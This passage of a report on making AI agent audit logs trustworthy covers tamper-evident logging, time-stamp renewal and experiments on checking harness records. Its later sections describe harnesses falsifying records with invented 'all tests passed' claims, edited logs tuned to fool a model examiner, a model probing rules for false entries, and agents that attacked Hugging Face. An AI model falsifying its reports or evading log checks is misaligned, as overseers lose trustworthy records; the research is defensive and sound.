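Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed separately from the one that ran, because the software in between can alter it. If the model proposed a payment of £480 and the tool sent £4,800, the two fields show where the error arose. Their record leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy. They say completeness is not a goal, because the recorder protects the events that reach it but cannot guarantee that every event does. Even detailed entries therefore don't remove the need for a second writer.

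Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a confirmation in the agent's own interface counts as authorization only if the agent ties it to a grant from the authorization server. But the draft's minimum requirements for audit logs omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, so a log could meet them without naming the recipient of an email or the payee of a transfer. According to Zhao and colleagues, the draft's successor, AIMS, has the same gap, although the software security group OWASP does recommend recording those arguments.

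The draft describes a transaction token that can tie a permission to a particular amount. But these tokens are usually short-lived, and the draft advises the services that receive them to log only an identifier or hash. Once a token is gone, the log could therefore lack the amount that was permitted.

Sharif leaves readable parameters out of the audit record to protect personal data. The record may contain only a hash of them, and an operator that wants the originals has to store them in a separate system. The hash alone would give a tribunal no clue to the parameters. A tribunal that already suspected a certain payee and amount could rebuild the parameters and check whether the hash matches, but every character would have to be right, including the payment reference.

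The August version of the draft adds two provisions that the March version lacked, and both make the logs better evidence. It requires high-risk systems to write an entry before any action that moves money, since an entry written afterwards cannot show that a check came first. It also recommends that a separate component write the log once an outside party has certified an agent's identity.

According to Nian and colleagues, *Audit trails for accountability in large language models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that follows a model through training, deployment and monitoring. The record has explicit fields for who acted and treats governance approvals as events. It has an event for the start of fine-tuning and none for an agent's tool calls, so it could help to show which model was in service in March 2026 but not what the purchasing agent bought.

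Two formal standards on logging were close to completion in September 2026. The international ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and the European prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval. Zhao and colleagues could not access either text. Sharif maps *Agent Audit Trail* onto both but describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on lifecycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency. Zhao and colleagues list both standards under titles about logging, so Sharif's mapping deserves little weight.

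None of the IETF drafts creates a legal duty, and they may change or lapse. The EU AI Act creates a duty for high-risk systems, but Zhao and colleagues point out that its logging article requires automatic recording of events without specifying which records would settle a given claim. Another IETF draft comes closer to the three conditions for support. Under it, records would make omissions detectable, and outsiders could verify them without the operator's cooperation.

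### The supplier payment again

The directors' statement that the firm "never authorized the payment" is not yet an auditable claim. They could make it auditable by stating that, in March 2026, the firm's purchasing policy required two people to approve a grant naming the payee and the amount before any payment to a new supplier, and that no such grant existed for this payment. The bank's entry for the payment, the authorization server's log and an archived copy of the policy would settle the claim.

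Because the dispute is about one payment, nobody has to prove anything about the agent's other purchases. The supplier can defeat the directors' claim with one valid grant that covers the payment, while the directors need a complete grant log to show that there was no such grant.

The wording of a grant could decide the dispute. If the server holds a grant that let the agent "make payments" until June, that grant would not satisfy a policy that requires a named payee, but it might satisfy one that allows standing permissions up to a limit.

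A log that met only the minimum set by Kasselman and colleagues would show the tribunal that the agent used the payment tool for the employee at a certain time and that the server allowed it. The tribunal would have to get the payee and the amount from the bank statement. The log's correlation identifier, a reference number for the transaction, could connect the two records only if the payment system had recorded the same number. The eight fields of Bindschaedler and colleagues would show far more, including hashes of the web pages that the agent read, but not necessarily the sentence in which the employee asked for a part. That sentence takes almost no space to store and may be the employee's whole defence, so the list above gives it its own field.

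The supplier would also have good reason to distrust the firm's authorization server, because the firm gains if no grant turns up and runs the system that would hold one. The same log would be more credible if an outside company ran the server, or if the supplier had received a signed copy of the grant with the order.

Even a clear finding that the payment broke the purchasing policy might not get the firm its money back. The verdicts Zhao and colleagues define concern stated policies and do not settle legal responsibility. English law can hold a firm to a deal that broke its internal rules if the firm led the other side to believe that whoever made the deal had authority to make it.

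## Tamper-evident records and how to keep them verifiable for decades

In the supplier dispute, the firm could have edited its own logs at any time over several years. Software can't fully prevent that, but a tamper-evident log lets anyone who checks it detect a later change. Most of the methods are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines signatures, time-stamps and hash trees to seal the record of a whole agent run, and presents only the combination as new. The seal must also remain verifiable until the dispute is settled, but the keys and algorithms behind it may not last that long.

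### Linking entries in time

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook. An inventor writes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages, so anyone who tampers with them later will probably leave marks. A digital file shows no such marks. A company could replace the notebook by keeping a dated copy of every document its clients send, but it could also read the documents, lose them, or help a client backdate one.

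Sending a hash instead of the document solves most of this. A good hash function is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same output. SHA-256, the usual choice today, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. The company, now called a time-stamping authority, adds the date to the hash, signs both with its private key and returns the result as a time-stamp. It learns nothing about the contents and has nothing to store.

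A corrupt authority could still sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore made each time-stamp include information from the one before. Suppose the authority issues time-stamp 500 for the firm's agent log on 31 March 2026 and time-stamp 501 for a bakery's recipe. Time-stamp 501 then contains the hash of the firm's log. If the firm persuades the authority in 2030 to issue a new time-stamp 500 for a rewritten log, the bakery's time-stamp will not match it. A tribunal that is still suspicious can check with the holders of 502, 503 and so on. The authority can't give a document a future date either, because it would need hashes that nobody has submitted yet. The only remaining fraud is to prepare a chain of fake time-stamps longer than any challenger will check.

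A time-stamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but not how much earlier it was created. It also preserves any false entries that were in the log when it was stamped, a problem that experiments on agents have confirmed. Haber and Stornetta saw that one way to establish both an earliest and a latest date is to build the link into the event itself. If every payment had to include a hash of the previous one, the sequence would show that each payment was made between the ones before and after it.

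### What an intruder can rewrite

Someone who controls the whole file containing a plain hash chain can change one entry, recompute every hash after it, and produce a chain that still verifies. To catch this, the checker needs either a hash saved outside the file before the change or a secret that the forger does not have.

Schneier and Kelsey worked out the secret-key approach in their 1998 paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine starts with a secret key, which it shares with a trusted machine. For each entry, the logging machine uses the key to compute an authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key.

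A hash cannot feasibly be reversed, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 5,000 finds the key for entry 5,001 but cannot compute the earlier keys. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log. Bellare and Yee, who also worked on the problem in the 1990s, named this protection of earlier entries forward integrity.

After the break-in, the intruder can write anything in new entries and can delete old entries, but cannot replace them. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires write-once hardware or a paper printout. Their method reveals a deletion the next time the two machines communicate, and a closing entry at the end of each file shows whether the last part is missing. Designers still forget to include a closing entry or any other record of the log's length. *Agent Trust Infrastructure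 (ATI)* (2026) reports a test of its own agent log in which the checks detected every kind of edit tried, such as a changed model name or a forged signature, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

Changing the keys over time protects the firm against hackers and against employees who later turn dishonest. It does much less for the supplier, who distrusts the firm itself. The firm could have kept a copy of the first key and used it in 2030 to rebuild the entire log with valid codes.

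Schneier and Kelsey suggested an extension in which separate machines regularly record each other's latest hash in their own logs. If the purchasing agent and the supplier's order system had swapped hashes with each order, neither the firm nor the supplier could have rewritten its earlier entries without contradicting the other's log.

### Proving one entry without the rest

Checking a hash chain can mean reading all of it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, gives an example in which proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take an 800-megabyte extract from a chain. Their 2009 prototype needed 3 kilobytes for the same proof because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure from around 1980.

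In a log with eight entries, for example, the software hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8. It then hashes them in pairs, so that h1 and h2 give h12, and h3 and h4 give h34. It hashes those two together to get h1234, and does the same with h5 to h8 to get h5678. Finally, it hashes h1234 and h5678 together into a single root, which changes if any entry changes.

Suppose entry 3 records the supplier payment. To prove that it belongs to the log, the firm produces the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The tribunal's expert then does the following:

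1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root saved in 2026.

If the two roots match, entry 3 was in the log when somebody saved the root. The expert doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which may concern other suppliers. This is an inclusion proof, and doubling the log adds only one hash to it. A proof for a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

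A consistency proof shows whether the log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The firm supplies h5678, and the auditor hashes it with the saved h1234. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are the same in both versions.

Less convenient log sizes need a few more hashes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling show in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that proving a seven-entry log extends a three-entry one takes four hashes, and that a log of a million entries needs at most 21. They also hash entries and internal nodes with different prefixes, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

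Laurie and colleagues' specification covers public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can search these logs for certificates that should not exist. But a dishonest log could show different versions to different readers, and each version would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues therefore advise treating each log as a trusted third party until there is a good way to compare what different readers have seen.

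Crosby and Wallach rely on auditors to detect tampering. If the company running the log knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can alter the entries beneath it, and the log is no longer tamper-evident. They would have clients pass each new root to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. In March 2026 the supplier had no reason to save a root from its customer's agent log, so its software would have had to save one automatically.

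### Anchoring the root outside the firm

Anchoring a hash tree means publishing its root where many people can see it. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed combining many clients' hashes into one tree each day and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries keep old newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Photographs from 2018 show Haber with a hash printed in *The New York Times*.

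The Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, uses a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend together. It keeps a hash chain of events and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then hashes the tree's root with the previous batch's anchored value, so a missing batch would leave a visible gap. Only the resulting 32-byte hash and a pointer to the previous anchor go on the blockchain.

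They tested it mainly on synthetic logs of 100 to 10,000 events, covering eight kinds of action such as file edits, database queries and approvals. They also replayed 38 events from five real SWE-agent runs and sent 100 anchors to a test network. For the tampering tests, they attacked a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two. A fork here means a second, conflicting history that starts from the same early entries.

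| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed tampering at one position in ten, the final event, because no later entry contained its hash. Merkle trees detected tampering at every position, but the test log's 10,000 events divided exactly into batches of 100, so the last event was always in a finished batch. In everyday use, up to 99 recent events would be waiting for their batch to close, and the 100% detection rate doesn't cover those.

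Only anchoring exposed the fork. Without it, a firm with two internally consistent histories could produce whichever one helped it in a lawsuit. Anchoring is weaker against a firm that waits to anchor until it knows whether anything has gone wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that someone outside the firm has to watch for late anchors.

### The cost of protection

In the paper's measurements, the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The abstract presents those totals as the added overhead, which was actually about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, part of it for more detailed fields. One event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because it triggered the signing of an anchor. The paper says a working system would be expected to submit the anchors in the background.

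Other prototypes gave similar results. *AuditWeave* (2026) took 22 microseconds to record a hash-chained event, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add it to an unprotected list. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* took about 174 microseconds to run all its checks on a request with one tool call, and most of that time was spent verifying signatures.

Systems that also decide whether to allow an action are slower. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reported an added delay of about 2.7 milliseconds per action. Nian and colleagues reported a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, but that includes a network round trip, a scan for attacks and the policy check, so sealing the record probably accounts for a small part of it. The 99th-percentile delay was 23.1 milliseconds, still much shorter than a model call.

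Storage is cheap as well, at least for the log itself. An operator whose agents produce a million events a day would need

1,000,000 × 512 bytes × 2,191 days ≈ 1.1 terabytes

to keep six years of them, which fits on one ordinary disk. The payloads are much larger. If each event came with 20 kilobytes of prompts, web pages and model replies, the total would be about 45 terabytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring once every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees. Anchoring the same events directly on Ethereum would cost $6,885.

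At a million events a day, the cheaper option costs about $50,000 over six years. But a firm worried about disputes years later hardly needs an anchor every few seconds. Anchoring once an hour, at the same assumed fees, would cost around $120 over the six years, and the firm could rewrite at most the last hour or so of its log without contradicting an anchor.

### Whom the parties have to trust

The methods for fixing a log's contents differ mostly in whom the other side must believe.

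| Method | Whom the parties must trust | What they need to settle in advance | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the storage | Who that will be | The device is lost or destroyed |
| Time-stamping authority | The authority, to date honestly and guard its key | Which authority to accept | A thief steals the key |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, and somebody who compares roots | Which log to use | The log shows readers different versions |
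| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and preserve its history | Which account belongs to the firm | The network is congested or fees rise |

Write-once storage is the only one of the four methods here that resists deletion; the other three can only show that a log has changed. US rules long required brokers to use write-once storage. But if the firm owns the device, the supplier still has to trust that the firm didn't replace it.

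Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only option for parties who have not agreed on an intermediary in advance. They are right that the parties do not have to choose a ledger together. But anyone checking the record still needs to know which account and recorder belonged to the firm, and the design leaves the firm to publish that information. A firm could run two recorders, anchor a different history with each, and reveal only the more favorable history in 2030. The supplier avoids this risk only if it learned the recorder's identity when the order was placed.

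They also did not test their system against a time-stamping authority or a transparency log, and they accept that either may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. A tribunal could also trust a well-known authority that the parties never discussed. For an ordinary purchase, time-stamps from two unrelated authorities would probably be enough.

### How proof ages

A time-stamp from March 2026 may be hard to rely on by 2034 even if nobody has touched the log.

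The authority's certificate may have expired, or someone may have stolen its key. The original time-stamp is still genuine, but a forger with the key could now make an identical-looking one with the same date. Bayer and colleagues showed how to solve this problem for ordinary digital signatures. The owner of a signed document has the document and signature time-stamped together while the signer's key is still safe. A later theft of that key then doesn't matter, because the pair existed when only the signer could have produced it.

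Algorithms weaken too, as computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. In *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007) noted that some signed data has to last 30 years or more. Their example of the information an archive might store included dates for RSA, a common signature method whose longer keys are harder to break. It listed 768-bit RSA keys as suitable until 1998, 1024-bit keys until 2008 and the hash function SHA-1 until 2010. Few algorithms on that list would have remained suitable for the length of a 25-year product claim.

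Converting a log to a new file format can break its proof without changing any facts, because a hash depends on every byte. Suppose the firm moves its logs to a new database in 2028 and exports them in JSON, a common text format. If the new software writes the fields in a different order, or writes 480.00 as 480, the hashes will no longer match. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a stricter binary format partly for this reason. An archive can convert a copy for everyday use, but it needs to keep the original bytes and some means of reading them. The same applies to encrypted logs, since replacing an outdated cipher also changes the bytes.

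Finally, the organizations that hold the evidence may close. Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps rely on at least some clients keeping theirs, and the bakery may be out of business by 2030. Gondrom and colleagues require the archive to preserve everything needed to verify a time-stamp, including the authority's certificates and revocation lists. An expert can then check the time-stamp even after the authority has closed. The log itself also needs a second copy stored elsewhere.

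### Renewing a time-stamp before it fails

The keeper of a record can deal with ageing keys and algorithms by getting a new time-stamp while the old one is still good. The new time-stamp has to cover both the document and the old time-stamp, because the old one contains only a hash of the document. If the hash function becomes weak, a forger who can find two documents with the same hash can substitute one for the other, and a new time-stamp that covers only the old one will fit both. Haber and Stornetta made this mistake when they suggested renewal in 1991, and corrected it with Bayer the following year.

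Gondrom and colleagues turned this into an internet standard with two kinds of renewal. Time-stamp renewal is used when a signature is weakening or a certificate is about to expire, and it covers only the previous time-stamp. If the hash function is weakening, hash-tree renewal is needed, which covers the original data and all the earlier time-stamps. The table shows both kinds applied to the firm's agent log, with invented dates after 2026.

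| Year | Reason | What the archive does | What it must still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | The log is new | Hashes the log with SHA-256 and gets time-stamp T1, signed with a 2048-bit RSA key | The log |
| 2029 | The RSA key is nearing retirement | Hashes T1 and gets T2 from an authority with a newer signature method | T1 |
| 2035 | Researchers start to doubt SHA-256 | Hashes the log, T1 and T2 with a new function and gets T3 | The log, T1 and T2 |

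If H is the new hash function and + means joining two values end to end, the archive sends the authority this value in 2035:

H( H(log) + H(T1 and T2) )

In 2040 an expert could start with T3, which is still valid, and confirm that it covers the log and both earlier time-stamps. The expert would then check that T2 was valid and SHA-256 was still secure when the archive obtained T3, and that T1 was valid when the archive obtained T2. These checks would prove that the log existed in this exact form in March 2026.

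The archive must meet every renewal deadline. Suppose it skipped the renewal in 2029 and somebody broke the RSA key in 2031. A new time-stamp in 2032 would prove only that the log existed in 2032, two years after the dispute began, and the firm could have rewritten it in the meantime.

The 2029 renewal is easy because it doesn't involve the log, and one new time-stamp can cover any number of old ones. The 2035 renewal needs all the data. A machine that hashes 500 megabytes a second would get through the 1.1 terabytes of events in under 40 minutes and the 45 terabytes with payloads in about a day, so a missing payload is more likely to be an obstacle than computing power. Losing or deleting one document doesn't invalidate the proof for the rest of the tree, which helps when the law requires a firm to erase somebody's data.

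Standard software can do both kinds of renewal. *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, part of the documentation for the Bouncy Castle cryptography library, lists a function for each. Knowing when to use them is harder to automate. Gondrom and colleagues leave it to the archive or the data's owner to watch for news that an algorithm is weakening, and they warn that the news may arrive too late. They advise keeping at least two separate evidence records that use different hash functions, and different authorities with different signature methods.

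### What the 2026 attacks mean for existing records

That advice looked more valuable after July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at the AI company used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack.

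The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack roughly halves the block size in the main calculation for recovering a secret key. Because the work grows exponentially with block size, an attacker would need only about the square root of the expected effort. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme on 29 July, a day after Anthropic's report.

This is unlikely to put any existing agent log at risk. Leiden University, which employs some of HAWK's designers, calls HAWK experimental in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic also reported a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and said that neither this nor the HAWK result currently affects any production system.

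Renewal protects archives when people can see a weakness coming, as they could with short RSA keys. But HAWK went from being a serious candidate to being withdrawn in a day. If a time-stamping authority had been using it, its clients would have had almost no time to renew, and those who also had a second record under a different method would have been much better off.

Two results in September concerned RSA itself. PostQuantum.com, a website about the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, reported that RSA-896 had been factored with Claude, 16 days after RSA-260 was factored. These are public challenge numbers of the kind found in RSA keys, and anyone who can factor the number in a key can forge its owner's signature. RSA-896 is 896 bits long, and RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits, is 862 bits long.

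A 2048-bit key is much harder to break than these lengths suggest. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, long the best method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, factoring a 2048-bit number takes around 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. The September results rule out keys of 896 bits or fewer, but on this estimate they leave 2048-bit time-stamps from 2026 safe for now. The estimate would no longer hold if somebody found a much faster method, as happened with HAWK.

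None of these results is an attack on SHA-256. SHA-256 has no key to steal or factor, so hash chains and Merkle roots that use it would survive a complete failure of RSA. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that linked time-stamps constrain dates even without signatures. A root printed in a newspaper in March 2026 would still be good evidence after such a failure, while a time-stamp that depended on an RSA signature alone would not. A large quantum computer would break RSA but leave SHA-256 with a comfortable security margin.

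Replacements for RSA already exist. The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum signature standards in August 2024. One of them, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, and HAWK was a candidate to be added to the set. NIST's draft timetable from November 2024 would deprecate 2048-bit RSA signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. A contract claim over the supplier payment stays open until March 2032, so an archive following that timetable would renew its RSA time-stamps at least once before the claim expires.

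The new signatures are larger. One from ML-DSA, another of the 2024 standards, is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 bytes for a signature made with a 2048-bit RSA key. Signing each of a million events a day would add about 5.3 terabytes over six years, several times the size of the log. Signing only the Merkle root of every 100 events would add 53 gigabytes.

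## Experiments on whether an outsider can check an agent's record

A seal can show that nobody has changed the firm's agent log since March 2026, but the tribunal also needs to know whether the log was accurate when the harness wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues tested how well an outsider can judge that. They ran agents in a sandbox that recorded each run independently, then gave the harnesses' records to readers who had not seen the runs. The title refers to the legal rule that bars a party from offering its own out-of-court statement as proof that the statement is true.

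### How the experiment worked

The agents repaired faulty software. Eight of the fourteen tasks recreated failures from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that wrote data when it should have changed nothing. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. Five harnesses attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 primary runs of up to seven minutes each. The team then repeated all 140 runs with a model from DeepSeek and did another 84 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using three of the harnesses.

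Three models from different vendors served as examiners. Each read the harness's record of a run and two files from outside the harness: the output of the failing test before the run, and the final changes to the code. The examiner had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, say whether the agent had fixed it, and quote supporting passages. Three models graded the answers, and a program identified who had written each quoted passage. In separate sessions, the examiners judged whether a record had been altered. Thirty-three human volunteers completed parts of the same work.

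The team registered the design before the first run and each later experiment before it began. Of 59 predictions about the later experiments, 45 held as written, and the paper lists the ones that failed. The team added a few measures after seeing results, including the rule that an answer counts as correct if two of the three graders accept it.

### What readers could tell from a record

| Reader | Named the fault | Said its evidence was corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated | Altered records found | Clean records flagged |
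|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records were good enough for diagnosis. Examiners who had the record named the fault in 74 to 91% of runs, compared with 3 to 17% for those who saw only the final code. The strictest of the three graders would have put the figure for examiners with the record at 49 to 72%.

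The examiners were much worse at judging their own evidence. The program counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from something other than the agent's own words, such as tool output that the harness had saved. In one run, a tool reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message said "All checks pass". Quoting the tool's output counts as corroboration, but quoting the agent's summary does not. The examiners overstated their corroboration by 18 to 55 percentage points. (Human volunteers agreed with the program on 82 of 100 sampled quotations.)

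Even the corroborated passages had mostly reached the examiner through the harness. Only 16 to 22% of quotations came from text the harness had not written, and all of that text was in the two extra files. An expert who told the tribunal that "the log and the tool output agree" might therefore be relying on the harness for both. The human examiners relied more on outside evidence, taking 56% of their quotations from the final code changes.

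To test whether tampering could be detected, the researchers made 115 altered copies of records by deleting, rewriting or inventing an entry in each. They refined the edits until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Claude was the most useful examiner, but it missed half of the altered copies. Gemini found far more of them but wrongly flagged about two in five unaltered copies.

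Suppose that somebody has altered one record in 20. A flag from Claude raises the chance that a record is altered from 5% to about 33%, while a flag from Gemini raises it only to about 10%. If Claude finds nothing wrong, the chance falls only to about 3%, so a clean report is weak evidence that the record is unaltered.

### Records that were false from the start

The altered copies simulate someone editing a log after the run. In another test, the researchers made aider, an open-source coding tool, falsify its record during 28 runs. In half of them, the tool never saved the model's first reply. In the other half, it added a paragraph that the model had not written, claiming that the agent had re-run all the tests and they had all passed.

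All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check despite the missing replies, because the chain hashed only what the harness wrote. This is an example of the gap between integrity and completeness that Zhao and colleagues proved in general.

When the researchers asked Claude what had happened in the runs with the invented paragraph, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's report every time. When they asked directly whether the record was faithful, it singled out the paragraph every time. But it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and it flagged only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek's model flagged honest records more often than those with a missing reply. A direct question can help a reader spot an unsupported claim, but it did not help either model detect a missing reply.

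As described earlier, the SWE-agent harness left refused tool calls out of its record. The researchers had not planted these omissions. Of the 412 tool calls GPT-5.5 sent to SWE-agent, 37 were missing from the record, across 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent had refused 21 because they arrived in a batch and 14 because they included a setting it does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two. The model received the refusals, but someone reading the record later would not see them.

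The gaps depended on the model. By a slightly stricter count, 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records were misleading with Claude, 12 with DeepSeek's model and 15 with GPT-5.5. An operator could therefore make its logs less complete by switching models, without changing the harness. The harness never carried out the refused calls, so such a gap would not hide a completed payment, but it could hide an earlier attempt to pay somebody else. That attempt might matter to a tribunal deciding whether the purchasing agent had been malfunctioning.

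### Comparing two accounts of the same run

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second logger at two points the harness can't bypass. One part logs everything that passes between the harness and the model. The other logs each program that starts and each file that changes on the computer. Both parts write to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service time-stamps the ledger.

Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Messages and tool results that are in the ledger but missing from the record are omissions. Anything in the record that never appeared in the ledger may be an invention or a rewrite.

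Suppose the ledger contains requests from the purchasing agent's model to pay two suppliers, but the agent log lists only one request. The query would report the missing request. If the log also contained the model reply "the employee has confirmed this supplier", but the ledger did not, the reverse check would report that sentence.

The researchers tried the checks under increasingly realistic conditions.

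| Test | False records found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifies its own record | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies of primary runs, mostly with rules written on those records | 98 of 115 | Not comparable, because the checks could see the originals |
| Altered copies of runs with DeepSeek's model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after later exemptions |
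| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The runs with DeepSeek's model produced the worst result. With only the exemptions the team had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of 115 clean records, or about a third. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the log of model traffic has no copy of it. Further exemptions cut the false alarms to one, but that figure is much less convincing because the team wrote them after seeing these records.

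For the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers therefore fixed the rules and exemptions before any records existed. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The query reported 15 of them, but these reports were correct, because SWE-agent had left things out. To test whether the rules were too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 clean records with the ledgers of different runs, and the reverse check flagged all 199.

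Including the two harnesses added later, there were no false alarms in 140 clean records. Even if the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%, and they were not fully independent because they repeated the same fourteen tasks. The query was noisier on one of the added harnesses, where it flagged 6 of 28 clean records because the harness had shortened long files.

A model with access to the rules tried to get false entries past them and found one gap. The researchers closed it, and every attempt in a second round failed.

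They also built a harness that reported a failed test as a pass, both to the model and in the record. The false result then entered the ledger's log of model traffic. But the log of programs contained the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit code revealed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 runs where the harness reported accurately.

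In two of the lying runs, Claude correctly said from the harness's record that the fault was unfixed, but wrongly said it was fixed after also receiving the ledger. Across the primary runs, the ledger barely changed how often examiners named the fault, although it raised the share of their quotations that came from outside sources by 5 to 12 percentage points. The ledger was most useful when software compared it mechanically with the harness's record.

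### Other designs for a second account

Several other projects rely on separate accounts of an agent's actions. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) scores harnesses using evidence that the agents can't manipulate, instead of the agents' own reports. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent witnesses at five points, including tool calls, memory and messages between agents. Each witness numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering, but only on channels that a witness monitors.

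*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a rule that is closer to what the supplier dispute needs, because it compares the log with changes in the outside world. Each change must match an action that the log lists as approved and executed, and each such action must match a change. A payment approved for one company but sent to another would break the rule. However, the paper's definition has the software running the agent supply both the log and the list of changes. A bank statement would be a better source for the list of changes.

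### How far the results reach

Dai and colleagues tested agents on short programming jobs, in which no agent bought anything or emailed a customer. In their sandbox, a program's exit code was often enough to show whether a test had passed. But a payment program's exit code might show only that the bank's system accepted a request. The tribunal would still need the bank's own record to confirm that the money arrived, particularly if the payment was the run's last step and its result never went back to the model.

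The second writer also leaves the employee's instruction largely unprotected. The reverse check doesn't cover the prompts a harness writes, because neither part of the second writer sees where they come from. If the harness had changed the employee's words before sending them to the model, the ledger would contain the changed version. A copy from the chat service where the employee typed the request would help, if that service was separate from the harness.

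The checks depend on each harness's file format. One harness stores its record as a database, and the team's registered scoring script for it found only 3 of 8 omissions because it searched an exported text copy that encoded the messages differently. After the team decoded the export, the same check found all 8, and the 52 of 56 in the table uses that corrected count. Somebody checking a 2026 log in 2030 would need the rules for the 2026 format, and possibly the software to read it.

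The design's largest assumption is that whoever keeps the ledger can be trusted. In the experiments, the same research team ran the harnesses, the sandbox and the ledger. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the team stopped the harness from writing to the outside part of the ledger or contacting the model by another route. But if the manufacturing firm kept its own ledger, it could rewrite both accounts so that they agreed.

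A model provider's copy would expose that, if it still existed. The team retrieved the 708 matching copies described earlier within 24 hours. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, or 73%. Every returned copy matched, but the other 158 calls could be checked only against records the researchers controlled. None of these tests shows whether anyone could obtain the copies after four years.

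Even skilled outside investigators may depend on the operator for records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked from more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI supplied. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator that also investigated the attack, OpenAI sent a fuller set in August after the investigators reported that the earlier data was incomplete.

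Overhead is a smaller obstacle. The logging added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledgers took up 2.78 times as much space as the records they were used to check, mostly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the system stored each version. Storing only what the checks need would reduce the ratio to about 1.08.

Repeating the work with three vendors' models makes the results more convincing, but the same team did all of it. The researchers have released their records, code and ledgers, so another group could check the analysis without running the agents again. A test on purchasing or customer-service agents would add more, especially if a separate organization kept the ledger.

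### When a record exists but does not answer the question

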